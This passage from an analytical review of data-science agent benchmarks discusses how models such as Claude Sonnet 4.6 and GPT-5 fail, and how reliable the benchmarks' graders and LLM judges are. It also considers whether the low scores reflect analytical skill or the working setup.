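| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.8% | 9.2% | 43.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.3% | 23.1% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| GUI-OWL-7B (open) | 97.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6's 119 failed tasks correspond to 50 failures because of trouble with the screen or the terminal and 69 because of code or reasoning. If it had solved the first 50, its score would have been about 75%, still below the human score. The open model hardly ever got far enough to make a mistake in the analysis. The open agents were mostly small models trained to operate software, so their results provide almost no evidence of how well open models analyze data. On LongDS, where agents run code directly, the open model Kimi K2.6 came within two points of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

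Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.21%, which would make the next version's score six times as high. But the breakdowns of its score by difficulty, number of stages and program used all fit 14 successes in 152 tasks, not 275. Rahman and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 123 tasks. If those runs broke down for technical reasons, the comparison between the two versions is less reliable, though they could not account for the whole 47-point gap.

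The limit of 15 actions per task may also have held back the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needed a median of 12 actions on the tasks it solved, so it had little room to correct an error. The team concluded that the limit was not the main obstacle after GPT-4o's score rose only from 24.54% to 25.81% with 50 actions. But GPT-4o failed mostly because it could not operate the screen, and more attempts don't help much with that. The team didn't report a test of Claude with a higher limit.

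In another test, GPT-4o's score rose from 19.34% to 20.73% when it was told to prefer the terminal. The agent still had to open the terminal and type into it using screenshots, so this result doesn't show that operating software is a minor problem.

### Grading the steps as well as the answer

A score for the final answer alone doesn't show where an analysis went wrong. *DSAEval*, whose 641 problems include image and text analysis, gives separate scores for reasoning (*S*ᵣ), code (*S*c) and the final result (*S*f). The overall score is

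0.3 *S*ᵣ + 0.3 *S*c + 0.4 *S*f.

Two language models judge the agent's notebook and report against a reference answer. They may accept a different method if it is valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 8.164 out of 10, ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.912 and GPT-5.2 with 7.713. All the models did better on tables than on images and free text.

An average of this kind can hide a poor result. A report with 9 for reasoning, 9 for code and 3 for the result gets 6.6 overall, the same as a report with 6, 6 and 7.5. The first report may contain a sound analysis that ends in a wrong number, which a user could easily mistake for a correct one. Readers therefore need the three separate scores, especially the one for the result.

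*DSAEval* also tested whether seeing their own plots helps agents. Scores were higher with the plots in all 12 comparisons (three models on four kinds of task), by 2% to 11%. Only two of the gains have a 90% interval clearly above zero, but the consistent direction suggests a small real benefit.

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) label every task in *AgenticDataBench* with the skills it requires. They had a language model break 6,510 programming solutions from Stack Overflow into steps, then repeatedly grouped similar steps until 433 skills remained, such as "Handling Missing Data". Of the 344 tasks, 102 come from the business of the financial company Ant Group. Language models generated the other 242 to cover the remaining skills, and experts revised them.

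The skill labels make it easy to check what a benchmark covers, for instance whether any task requires joining two tables. They are less useful for finding an agent's weaknesses. Tasks require 23.5 skills on average, so when an agent fails one, you can't tell from the failure which skill it lacked. The average skill appears in only about 19 tasks (344 × 23.5 / 433), so an agent's success rate on those tasks would have a margin of error of up to 23 percentage points, and more for rarer skills.

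Yuan and colleagues also located errors by grading an earlier stage of the work, the workbook descriptions that agents wrote for 12 DSBench challenges. A program compared each description with a correct one prepared by people and penalized missing and invented items. Agents could usually read the cells but had more trouble recognizing that one sheet contained several tables or working out how the tables were related. An expert who knows the data but can't program could correct such a description before the agent does any calculations.

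### How well the teams checked their graders

The check of the model judge is much more thorough in LongDS than in DSBench, where people reviewed 100 answers by a single weak model. Xu and colleagues had people grade 450 answers from five models without seeing the verdicts of the LongDS judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The human grades matched the judge's verdicts in 93.1% of cases. The judge was somewhat lenient: 22 of the 229 answers it accepted were wrong, and 9 of the 221 it rejected were right. If the same rates apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its true score is about 46% instead of 48.45%.

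Only one person graded each answer, so the check doesn't show how often two people would disagree. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the models tested, but it came last, so there is no sign that it favored its own answers.

DAB checks answers with scripts, so it needs no model judge. Its reference answers are unusually trustworthy because the team calculated them from the original data before making that data messy. But the scripts pass a response that gives wrong answers alongside the right one, so DAB's low scores are, if anything, too high.

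*DSAEval* chose its two judges from three candidates by comparing their grades with human grades. None of the candidates was being tested, but one was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as the winner. The reference answers are also a concern because language models drafted them, although people reviewed the drafts.

In DSAgentBench, a second annotator checked every task and its script. The two annotators approved 86% of the tasks at first and revised the rest until both agreed. People still failed 15% of the tasks. Some of those failures may come from scripts that are too strict, which would lower the agents' scores too.

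### Whether the low scores reflect data analysis

Operating desktop software is a separate skill from writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in *DSAEval*, where it could run code directly, but solved fewer than one in ten of the tasks it attempted on a desktop. The desktop result matters to companies that want an agent to work in the programs their staff already use, and much less to those that give their agent a Python sandbox.

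Keeping track of definitions is harder to separate from analysis. An analyst who calculates everything correctly for the wrong group of users has made an analytical mistake, whatever the cause. The faulty plans in DAB, such as averaging the averages, are also analytical mistakes, but extracting dates from text is closer to programming. *DAComp* tests data preparation and analysis separately. Agents completed fewer than 20% of the data-engineering tasks and averaged below 40% on open-ended analysis.

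The scaffold also accounts for part of the low scores. On 12 LongDS sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 65.55% in Codex and 56.98% in the simple scaffold that Xu and colleagues used for their main results. In *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis*, Zhu and Chen (2026) let a system revise its own scaffold, and its data-analysis score rose from 0.356 to 0.717. A low score in a simple scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

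The most direct way to measure the effect of a working condition is to run the same tasks without it. Rahman and colleagues could give agents the desktop tasks with a Python sandbox, and Xu and colleagues could rewrite each request to include every definition it needs. The DAB team has already done much of the work for such a test, because it has the clean datasets from which it calculated the reference answers. If an agent scored 80% on those and 40% on the messy versions, the scattered and inconsistent data would have halved its successes. If it scored 45% on the clean data and 40% on the messy versions, the main difficulty would be the questions.
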